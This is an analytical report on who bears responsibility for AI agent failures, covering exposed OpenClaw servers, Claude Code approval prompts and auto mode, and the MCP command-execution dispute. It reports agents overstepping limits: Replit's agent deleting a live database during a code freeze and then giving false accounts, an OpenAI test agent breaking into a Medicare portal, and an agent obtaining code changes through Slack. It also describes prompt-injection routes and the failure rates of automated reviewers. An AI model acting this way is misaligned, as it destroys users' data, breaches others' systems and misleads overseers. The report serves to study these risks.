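The piano teacher's agent stops whenever she closes her laptop, so she rents a small server that stays on. The project made this easy by adding guides for five cloud hosts in version 2026.1.29, including one for a "one-click deployment". OpenClaw's contributors clearly expected people to put it on servers, although Censys describes it as designed to run locally.

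On the laptop, she opened the control panel in a browser on the same machine, so the local-only setting didn't block her. Now that the server is in a data centre, the same setting blocks her at home along with everyone else. The project recommends a private, encrypted connection to the server, but setting one up takes some knowledge, and it is quicker to make the gateway listen on all interfaces. That would have done little harm on the laptop, because a home router normally blocks uninvited connections, but a rented server usually has its own public address. The change lets her open the control panel from home, but it also lets anyone on the internet reach the login page.

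She could also leave the gateway's setting alone and put a reverse proxy in front of it, a web server that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. This can defeat the default less visibly. The gateway automatically gave some trust to connections from its own machine, and because the proxy runs on that machine, a visitor from anywhere could appear to be local. The project tightened its handling of proxies in version 2026.1.24-3, and the gateway now rejects proxied connections it cannot attribute to a visitor.

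A firewall may not protect her either. Docker sends traffic to containers by a separate path, so the server's ordinary firewall rules may not apply to it. The project's documentation supplies extra rules for this. The hosting company Virtua Cloud's *Deploy OpenClaw Securely on a VPS* tells customers that the wide setting is correct for Docker, which must reach the gateway inside the container. The guide relies on the host machine to block access from outside. This is sound advice for someone who follows the whole guide, but a customer who skips the firewall step is protected only by the login.

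Censys found that most of the copies of OpenClaw it could see required a token, a long password that the gateway checks, before showing anything. But until version 2026.1.29, users could run the gateway without authentication. That release removed the option and required a token, a password or a verified identity from one private-network service to connect.

The same release fixed a flaw that let an attacker steal the token if the owner followed a malicious link. Techzine notes that the attack worked even on a gateway that accepted only local connections. A user who had kept every network default could still lose control of the agent, and her only remedy was to update.

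### Why the counts differ

The published counts range from about 17,000 to more than 135,000, although the companies made them within about two weeks of one another.

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Result | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 copies | Web-page titles with either of the two earlier names |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | 17,470 copies | Web-page titles with any of the three names |
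| By 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | 24,034 copies | Web-page titles |
| By 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | 40,214 copies at 28,663 addresses | The small icon that a browser shows for the page |
| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in news reports | More than 135,000 copies | Running total of a continuing scan |

The three searches by page title roughly agree. Hunt.io looked for more names than Censys and still found fewer copies, so the companies' databases probably cover different parts of the internet. The search by icon found many more copies, 40,214, but only 23,505 of them showed an active control panel, which is close to the results by title. The best estimate therefore seems to be that the number of reachable control panels was in the low twenty thousands at the start of February.

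The largest number is harder to interpret. It comes from *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, a news article about a report SecurityScorecard had released that Monday. SecurityScorecard says in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that it found over 40,000 copies in the first 24 hours. The total kept growing, which the company attributes to new users. Censys had seen a twentyfold rise in a week, so real growth is plausible. But a scan that keeps running also finds more of the copies that were there from the start, and the total does not separate those from new ones.

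Estimates of the share of OpenClaw copies that an attacker could have taken over also vary. SecurityScorecard's own article gives 35.4%, which matches HEAL Security's report of 15,200 vulnerable copies at 42,900 addresses. Infosecurity Magazine and SiliconANGLE (2026) both give 63%, a figure from an earlier stage of the same scan.

Hunt.io also looked up the owners of a sample of 2,500 addresses. Hosting companies owned 98.6% of them, and only 36 belonged to internet providers or business connections. Hunt.io concludes that most were intentional server installations. That is fair, but someone can install an agent on a server on purpose and still expose its control panel by accident. The sample is also weak evidence about laptops, since a home router would usually hide them from the scan whatever their settings.

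Hunt.io's other claims need more caution. It describes Clawdbot and Moltbot as separate offshoots of OpenClaw, but they are earlier names for the same software. Its account of the January flaw also conflicts with those of Techzine and the University of Toronto. Its figures are still useful once the naming error is corrected. On 3 February, 91% of the panels still carried one of the old names, so most of their owners had probably not installed the version released five days earlier, which fixed the flaw and required a login.

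### What the project has changed

The contributors had begun to tighten defaults before the surge. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* changed the default so that the agent no longer accepted direct messages from unknown senders. The compulsory login followed three weeks later. The current documentation again lists a mode without authentication, but only for local use, and the set-up process does not offer it. A gateway set to accept non-local connections will not start without a login.

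Some later changes concern add-ons, which give the agent new abilities but can carry malicious code. In February, the project added a scanner that checks their code. Since a test release at the end of March, OpenClaw has blocked an installation by default if the scan fails or finds something dangerous.

OpenClaw's changelog labels 17 fixes in versions 2026.2.1 to 2026.2.6 as security fixes. About six of them, or a third, concern who may log in or give the agent orders, such as a rule that only the owner can link a WhatsApp account. Another six keep the agent away from files or internal network addresses it should not reach. These counts give only a rough idea of the weaknesses being repaired, because they cover about a week and don't show how serious each weakness was.

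OpenClaw also has a security audit command, which predates most of the exposure. Its checks include whether outsiders can reach the gateway, whether strangers can message the agent, and whether the agent can run commands without approval. The documentation tells users to fix public exposure immediately, but the command's automatic repair option doesn't do this. It restricts open group chats, hides sensitive details in logs and tightens file permissions without changing the network settings. Changing those automatically could cut an owner off from her own server, which is a reasonable argument for asking first. The larger weakness is that the owner has to know about the command and run it, which she is unlikely to do if she widened the gateway's setting to save time.

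In February, OpenClaw (2026) added an automatic updater but left it off by default. People who run software on their own machines often want to choose when it changes, and an update can break a working agent. But with the updater off, a safer default in a new version does not protect copies already installed unless their owners update them manually, and a volunteer project has few other ways to reach those owners.

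OpenClaw loosened one default in May 2026, when it began to treat machines at Fly.io as containers, so the gateway there listens on all interfaces unless the user chooses otherwise. The project now accepts this where a local-only gateway would be useless, and relies on the login to keep strangers out.

### Who the vendor is

Microsoft writes Copilot Studio, sets its defaults and charges customers for it. OpenClaw's contributors write the software and set its defaults without pay, and a hosting company may be the only business that the user pays to run the agent. The most useful test of responsibility is who chose the settings that apply if the user changes nothing.

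For an ordinary installation on a laptop, the project set the defaults. Its contributors chose the local-only gateway, and they also chose to let the agent run commands without asking, which is no safer because the software is free. Sensible defaults don't require many resources. The project made its login compulsory within days of the surge, without a security department or a budget anything like Microsoft's.

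Making contributors pay for the damage would be much harder to justify. They have no contract with the piano teacher and earn nothing from her use of the software, and many might stop publishing their work if they could lose their savings over it. European law largely exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity for similar reasons. So the project can be responsible for its design even where it would be unreasonable to make it pay compensation.

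A hosting company that offers a finished installation is in a different position because it charges for the service, knows that the machine will have a public address, and can set the listening address, the firewall and the login before the customer arrives. E2B's quick start, for example, makes the gateway listen on all interfaces and turns off the check that recognises the owner's own devices, using a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". It still requires a token, but the sample code uses one printed in the guide if the customer has not set her own. The machine shuts down after an hour, which limits the harm, but a customer who copies the code gets weaker protection than the project intended and may not realise that she has chosen it.

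The project still has some control over what hosts can do. Its current version ignores the setting that turned off the device check, and it won't start with sample tokens it recognises from published examples. After a host upgrades to that version, the host's old instructions can no longer weaken the device check.

Cloud providers could also have found many of the exposed agents themselves. Three companies (DigitalOcean, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent) accounted for 74% of the addresses in Hunt.io's sample, and Hunt.io suggests that providers notify affected customers. A provider could check for exposed agents from the outside, as Censys did without any access to the machines, and email the owners. This would not require looking at customers' files, which a company that rents out computing power has good reason to avoid.

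A host's responsibility should depend on how much it set up. If the piano teacher rents an empty server, installs OpenClaw and widens the setting despite the warning in the documentation, the host has supplied only the machine, and she is responsible for that choice as the deployer. If she instead presses a button on the host's website and receives an agent whose control panel is already open to the internet, she has made no choice about its security, and the host is effectively its vendor.

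## Coding agents whose users switch off approval

A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. OpenClaw's contributors chose to let their agent run commands without asking. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, instead asked for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Many users turned the prompts off or approved nearly all of them.

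Suppose a programmer at the factory asks Claude Code why the order system shows some deliveries a day early. The agent can read the code without asking. It then asks for approval to run the tests, install a missing package and edit the file that calculates dates. Each time, she sees the proposed action and answers yes or no. If she goes to lunch, the agent waits at the next prompt until she returns. She can avoid this by clicking "don't ask again" for one kind of command, writing a rule that always allows it, or starting the session in a mode that skips every prompt. Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the name of the switch for that mode. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Full Access.

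### How many people skip the prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, covering interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so these experienced users had averaged about five or more sessions a day since signing up. The 40% figure therefore describes very heavy users, who may have differed from other users from the start.

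People who keep approval prompts on rarely refuse one. Two Anthropic posts report how often users accept them: *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period its figure covers.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with every approval prompt bypassed. It also found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules to allow some of these commands, and Anthropic considers many of the rules so broad that they effectively allow everything.

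All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and published the later ones to justify changing its default. Sarkar (2025), a study Anthropic cites, offers some outside support. It found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code an agent had written, although accepting code is not the same as skipping approval prompts.

Anthropic also looked at agents that customers had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. People seem to review less on complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot.

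### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but people are more likely to disagree about the best approach than about whether to run the tests.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

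The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, so 13.6% probably understates how carefully people guard a real database. Low stakes don't as easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were equally low throughout. The drop could partly reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few, but we would expect it if approval fatigue is real.

After a long session, a click on "yes" is poor evidence that the user considered the command. A vendor that uses the click to blame the user has a weak case, because the vendor decided how many prompts to show and could have shown far fewer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 actions by agents on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A product that asked for approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt users rarely enough for them to read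 each prompt.

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. They interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This is weak evidence that they are watching for danger, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Users also have to be at the screen to interrupt the agent. From the same data, Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, and that what matters is whether someone can step in. The experiment with the dangerous command is better evidence against requiring approval of every action than the interruptions are.

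### What vendors offer in place of prompts

| Approach | What it can stop | What gets past it | Work for the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt before each action | Anything the user reads and rejects | Whatever she approves out of habit | A decision at every step |
| Restricted workspace | Damage outside the workspace | Damage inside it, or through any access she has added | Setting up each new capability |
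| Automated review | Actions that a second model judges dangerous | Actions that it misjudges | Occasional wrong refusals |
| Limits on irreversible operations | Permanent loss in systems the vendor runs | Changes to other people's systems | Restoring what the agent broke |

A restricted workspace, or sandbox, is the strongest of these protections while it stays closed. The factory's programmer would soon have to open it, because the agent needs the network to install a package and the order database to check a date. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain, which helps explain why people skip the approval prompts instead.

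Anthropic's main response to users switching off approval is automated review. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the programmer can inspect and undo such edits later. Before most other actions, including shell commands, a second language model quickly decides whether to block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews it more carefully. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive but wrong. The default rules list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including mass deletion and turning off logs.

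A blocked agent tries to find a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to decide. If there is no user to ask, the software shuts the agent down, which is a sensible default for an unmonitored agent.

The full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but counted something vague as consent. If the factory's programmer typed "clean up the test orders" and the agent tried to delete a table that also held real orders, the check might allow the deletion because she had asked for a clean-up.

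Auto mode did better than the paid testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that it would have allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing because users had chosen their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. It also relied on a model to grade the harm.

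Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take over coding agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Almost none (0.09%) succeeded with every approval prompt bypassed, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds. Automated review made a clear difference for Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of attempts succeeded with Full Access and about 6% with Codex's Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

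Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had recommended isolated environments even with auto mode on. In August the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode is probably a safer default for someone who has stopped reading prompts, but a worse one for the rare user who reads them all. Anthropic conceded that the switch was "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers. The new default also moves responsibility towards the vendor. Anthropic can say that a programmer agreed to a deletion if she approved it herself, but not if its second model approved it and she had only accepted the product's default settings.

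### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds apps from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app for that community. According to SaaStr, he had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent ran a query, got an empty result and deleted the live production database, which contained 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles.

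The product allowed this because each app had a single database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin had not realised. His freeze was only text in a conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Unlike withholding a permission, which makes an action impossible, an instruction only makes a language model less likely to choose it.

The agent then produced a false statement that the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature covered database changes. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on this. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, records reports that the agent invented test results.

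The shared database is enough to explain the loss. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's later explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this is not a reliable account of the cause, because a language model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the agent's deletion of a live database was unacceptable and should never be possible. Within days, Replit began automatically giving each app separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this as a beta release in which the agent's experiments go to the development database by default. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

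Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. But if the agent removes a table or column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to the production database when the user next publishes the app. A user who publishes without noticing the change could presumably still lose live data, so the protection again depends partly on the user checking before publishing. SaaStr also doubted that the planning-only mode would enforce a code freeze.

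Even so, the Replit deletion is a strong example of a risk that a vendor can remove by design. Lemkin's eleven warnings had no effect, while separate databases for development and production would have prevented the deletion without any warnings. Replit began providing them within days, so cost was evidently not what had stopped it earlier. Lemkin could have asked how the databases were set up, but Replit was selling to people who do not know to ask.

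A vendor can restore data from backups only on systems it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, described a case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A backup at the assistant's vendor would not have restored that customer's place.

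### The Medicare portal and the unread record

Lemkin was working with the agent when it deleted his data, so he noticed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find out, although it had the records.

OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test, so the company was both vendor and deployer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Its task was to research public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

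According to OpenAI's later email, the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the agent viewed non-public aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

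| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old records |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |

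OpenAI found the breach only because a July breach at the AI company Hugging Face had led it to search its past tests. Information Age describes a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The wider search for similar incidents has since grown to about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Storing records is much cheaper than reading them, so logs pile up unread, and few deployers could pay for a search like this after a breach.

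The Australian government's systems had also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the intrusion might never have come to light without the company's email. The email went unread for a day and a half.

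OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon told the hearing that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they run, with an alarm if they use the internet improperly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company alert the state of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours. The Medicare notification had taken 83 days. The alarm did not prevent the New South Wales breach. To do that, the monitoring system would have to block an action before it takes effect, as auto mode tries to do.

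### What monitoring exposes

OpenAI could reconstruct the agent's steps because it had kept a detailed record of them. A vendor that kept the same record for every customer would hold a lot of private material. The log of the factory programmer's sessions would contain source code, everything she typed to the agent, and perhaps passwords and customers' addresses. Her employer could also use it to see when she started work and how often she needed help. She might reasonably object to a manager reading that, even if she accepts that somebody should catch a mistaken deletion.

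The privacy objection is strongest against human readers and long storage, and weaker against an automatic check at the moment the agent acts. When the model runs on the vendor's servers, as Claude does, the vendor already receives the text to produce the next step, so having a second model examine the proposed command adds little exposure if the vendor keeps only the result. Auto mode's reviewer does not receive the contents of files the agent has read. Anthropic left them out mainly so that hidden instructions could not influence the decision, but this also limits how much private material the reviewer handles.

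Recording less makes later investigation harder. If OpenAI had kept only alarms, and no alarm had existed in June, it would have had nothing to search in August. Privacy limits also make findings harder to check. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude classify users' sessions and reported only grouped results. Its researchers could not inspect the underlying data to correct Claude's errors. Outsiders can work under similar limits. Anthropic has let three research institutions run their own studies of Claude usage through a privacy-preserving tool.

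If the log stays on the user's own machine, as it does with OpenClaw, the vendor doesn't have it. This suits a hobbyist whose agent can harm little beyond her own files. It works less well for anyone else, because the vendor can't spot a pattern across many customers, and an agent that can run any command on the machine may be able to delete the log. A company can protect the log by sending it to a separate system that the company controls and the agent cannot change.

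The factory could reasonably log each command and its result for several months, keep the programmer's conversation for a much shorter time, and let a colleague open either record only after an alert. The vendor would have to build a product that can separate the two kinds of record, and the factory would have to tell the programmer who can read them. Privacy is a good reason for these limits, but not for shipping an agent with no automatic check on deletions or payments, because that check can work without any colleague reading what she typed.

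## The Model Context Protocol and the vendors' case for shared responsibility

If the factory's programmer wants her coding agent to look up delivery dates, she has to connect it to the order database. Many products, including Copilot Studio, support such connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In April 2026, security researchers said that a design choice in Anthropic's MCP code put up to 200,000 servers at risk. Anthropic considered the design sound and left developers responsible for using it safely. Vendors make much the same argument about agents in general and call it shared responsibility.

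### How one design reaches many products

A company with four agent products and ten internal systems could need 40 connectors to link them. With a common standard, it needs one MCP server for each system. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent a set of actions, such as looking up an order, and any product that supports the standard can use it.

Agent products reach some of these servers over a network, but the dispute concerns servers that run on the same machine as the product and communicate with it through STDIO (standard input/output). The product starts such a server by running a command from a settings file, and the two programs then exchange text. When the programmer adds a command that starts a server for the order database, she gains no new power over her laptop, because she could have typed the command herself.

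Developers can avoid writing this code by using Anthropic's software development kits, which are packages of ready-made code available in ten programming languages. Other toolkits build on these kits. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* explains that the researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. They suspected LangChain, the toolkit that supplied its MCP connection, and then traced the behaviour to the Anthropic code beneath it. GPT Researcher's developers had inherited Anthropic's decision through LangChain.

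Anthropic's competitors rely on the protocol too. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google DeepMind followed, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

### The April 2026 dispute

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* criticizes Anthropic's kits for running the command in the settings and only then checking whether it started an MCP server. If it did something else, the user sees an error message, but the command has already run.

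The danger arises when somebody other than the machine's owner can influence the settings. Suppose the factory buys an agent builder with a web page where staff can add tools. If the builder passes their entries to the kit without checking them, anyone who can open the page can run commands on the server behind it. OX Security says it ran commands on six live platforms. Coding agents are also vulnerable, because instructions hidden in a document may lead an agent to edit its own settings file. In the coding tool Windsurf, this required no action by the user.

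The figure of 200,000 servers is an upper estimate. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing safeguard, reports that the researchers confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet. OX Security, which sells a product that detects unsafe uses of the kits, also cites more than 150 million downloads. That appears to be the sum of 73 million for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP are other developers' packages that depend on Anthropic's kit, so a single installation can count twice. The total is evidence of the code's popularity but a poor guide to how many people are at risk.

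According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic told the researchers that running the command was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that it considered the design "a secure default". ITPro quotes another statement in which Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because the user must approve the change to the settings file. It later revised its security policy to advise caution with STDIO connections. The Model Context Protocol security policy also lists attacks between a product and its local server among intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities.

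Other companies gave the researchers similar answers. LangChain said that application authors must check input from untrusted sources, and the coding tool Cursor pointed out that users have to click to accept a change. Google said it knew of an issue in its Gemini command-line agent but planned no fix soon. flyingpenguin takes these replies as a sign of shallow thinking across the industry, but the companies may have answered alike because a product can't start a local program without running a command. The replies add little independent support for Anthropic's position, since all these companies build on the same protocol.

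Anthropic's case is weakest where it relies on the user's approval. When the company changed Claude Code's default in August, it cited users' habit of approving almost everything. In the agent builder example, the factory would not even see an approval prompt when a stranger filled in the settings page.

### Fixing the code once or thousands of times

OX Security proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin lists. The weaknesses in the last column are not part of the proposals.

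| Proposed change | Effect | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared programs only | The kit starts only programs that a manifest names, instead of any command | Someone who can edit the manifest can still add a harmful program |
| Permitted commands | The kit blocks high-risk programs by default | Some permitted programs can run other code |
| "Dangerous mode" switch | A developer must opt in before a product can build commands from changing input | A developer in a hurry can turn it on |
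| Marketplace checks | Directories of MCP servers require a signed security manifest from a verified developer | Harmful settings can arrive by other routes |

The argument for acting upstream is that Anthropic could change ten kits, while otherwise each of the more than 200 open-source projects that OX Security counts as affected would need its own repair. Scholars who apply economics to law similarly argue that responsibility should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Downstream repairs were also slow. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* credits the researchers with getting more than ten serious vulnerabilities patched, but OX Security's table lists only three of ten as patched.

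Developers who tried to protect their products did not always succeed. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports that the researchers got around protections in two products, Flowise and Upsonic. Flowise had limited which commands users could enter, much as Anthropic expects developers to do. flyingpenguin concludes that developers cannot do this job. But the failure also counts against OX Security's second proposal, because a filter in Anthropic's kit could have the same weakness, though Anthropic could then fix it once for everyone.

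OX Security exaggerates when it claims that an upstream change would protect every product instantly. Products already in use would keep the old code until their developers updated it, and developers would put off an update that broke working servers.

The "dangerous mode" switch seems the best of the four. Commands fixed by the programmer would work as before, and only products that build commands from outside input would need the switch. The switch would have alerted GPT Researcher's developers to a risk they had apparently missed. Anthropic can reasonably say that developers must check what strangers type into their products, but that doesn't justify omitting a warning from the code.

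Anthropic may not have been free to make the change alone. In December 2025, about a month before the researchers contacted the company, it had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. But in the replies that ITPro and flyingpenguin quote, Anthropic defends the design itself and does not mention lacking the authority to change it.

Companies between Anthropic and the user could also have prevented some of the harm. The researchers submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories of MCP servers. Nine published it, one did not respond and GitHub rejected it, according to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The researchers also found 915 copies of LangFlow, IBM's agent builder, on the public internet. LangFlow's MCP settings page did not require a login, and adding one was IBM's responsibility regardless of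 what Anthropic did with its kits.

### From cloud storage to agents

Shared responsibility became a standard idea in cloud computing partly because customers misunderstood the service. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), many early customers thought Amazon Web Services would safeguard any data they stored with it. Amazon taught them that it secured the cloud itself and they had to secure what they put there. If the factory rents storage, for example, the provider maintains the machines and keeps each customer's data separate, while the factory decides who may open its folder of supplier contracts.

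This division suits storage fairly well. The provider cannot tell which files are confidential, but the factory can, and it can check the folder's setting. A private folder also stays private until somebody changes the setting.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies the idea to agents and states that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". Its best example is an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that the invoices can go through. It has access to the payment system, and the recipient and amount are within its limits. But a renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts. The vendor cannot determine that boundary from the permissions, because it depends on what the company meant the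 agent to do.

The guide does not leave everything to the deployer. It divides the duties according to who runs the agent.

| Duty | If the deployer runs the agent | If a provider runs the agent platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the language model | Model provider | Model provider |
| Securing the system that runs the agent | Deployer | Mostly the platform provider |
| Protecting stored credentials | Deployer | Platform provider, where it stores them |
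| Deciding what the agent may reach and do | Deployer | Deployer |

Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, similarly argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that a company's security chief should limit what an agent can do and then deliberately accept the remaining risk. Administrators of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can remove individual actions from its list of tools, so that it can draft an email but not send one. Removing the supplier agent's tool for changing payment details would have prevented the factory's bank-account fraud in the same way. The factory can judge whether it needs that tool, but no vendor could make that choice for all its customers.

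Clinton holds employees accountable when they use an agent directly. He concedes that accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses someone's access in systems that person is not watching. The vendors' argument is therefore least settled for unmonitored agents, such as the purchasing clerk's agent running at 11.40 pm.

Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, gives the deployer a larger share of the responsibility. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and approval rules around it), the tools and the environment it runs in. Pik makes the deployer responsible for the harness, tools and environment. He is technology chief of Backslash, which sells security products for those three parts.

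His division is too simple for the products that office workers use. Microsoft writes most of Copilot Studio's harness, and the clerk adds a few sentences of instructions to it. Deployers may not fully control their tools either. Pik describes a security team that found 14 connected MCP servers. Three of them, which the team had approved, had received updates in the previous week that nobody had reviewed.

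### When the model changes underneath the deployer

A language model interprets every instruction and email that an agent receives. The vendor chooses or supplies the model, and the deployer cannot inspect it to predict how it will interpret the next message. Cloud storage has no comparable component, because upgrading the provider's machines does not change who can open a private folder.

Clinton describes how a new model changed the behavior of one of Anthropic's agents. The agent, which helped staff respond to technical failures, could read system logs, use the workplace chat program Slack and draft a report. His team judged that the worst it could do was post mildly sensitive log entries in a restricted channel. In November 2025, they replaced its model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a failure, the agent found the cause before anyone arrived. It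 then messaged a second agent, which could write code, to request a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached the live system.

Clinton concludes from the episode that controls work even when a model behaves unexpectedly, and in this case the human review did work. He advises companies to limit access and actions instead of relying on what today's models can't do. The advice is good, but his team had limited the agent's access and still underestimated what it could get done. The agent had no tool for writing code, yet it obtained a code change through Slack. Slack access had seemed harmless while the model used it only to post updates.

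Anthropic was unusually well placed to handle the surprise. It had made the model, its staff could read a record of the model's reasoning, and a reviewer had to approve the code change. The factory might have none of these advantages. If its platform vendor replaced the model overnight, the clerk's instructions and permissions would look the same the next morning, but she could no longer rely much on her earlier test on two old messages. The vendor should therefore be responsible for the change. It could announce a new model in advance, keep the old one available for a few weeks and test for changes in how agents use their tools. The factory would still have to decide whether the agent needs those tools.

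How much monitoring the deployer must do also depends on what the vendor supplies. In July 2026, Clinton wrote that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not capture activity in Claude Cowork. Administrators could send a detailed record of Cowork's actions to their own security system, but they had to set this up.

SiliconANGLE proposes that vendors and customers agree, before an agent goes live, on who is responsible for each step from the original request to recovery after a mistake. The vendor would be responsible for tested defaults, reliable records and a way to restore its product. The customer would define the agent's purpose and authority and decide when business could safely resume. A bank could negotiate such an agreement with its suppliers, but the purchasing clerk, who built her agent in an afternoon, could not, and the product's defaults would determine most of these responsibilities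 for her.

### Why banks began to protect their customers' devices

Banks once had a similar reason to leave security to their customers. A bank does not own a customer's computer, and only the customer knows whom they mean to pay. Yet over the past two decades, banks have kept adding protections to customers' devices and payments, largely because regulators and courts made banks bear more of the losses.

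The first efforts were poor. After American regulators called for stronger logins in 2005, some banks began showing each customer a familiar picture, whose absence was meant to warn of a fake website. Researchers found a way around this within a year, and studies showed that customers ignored a missing picture. Criminals then began using software that took over a computer after its owner had logged in.

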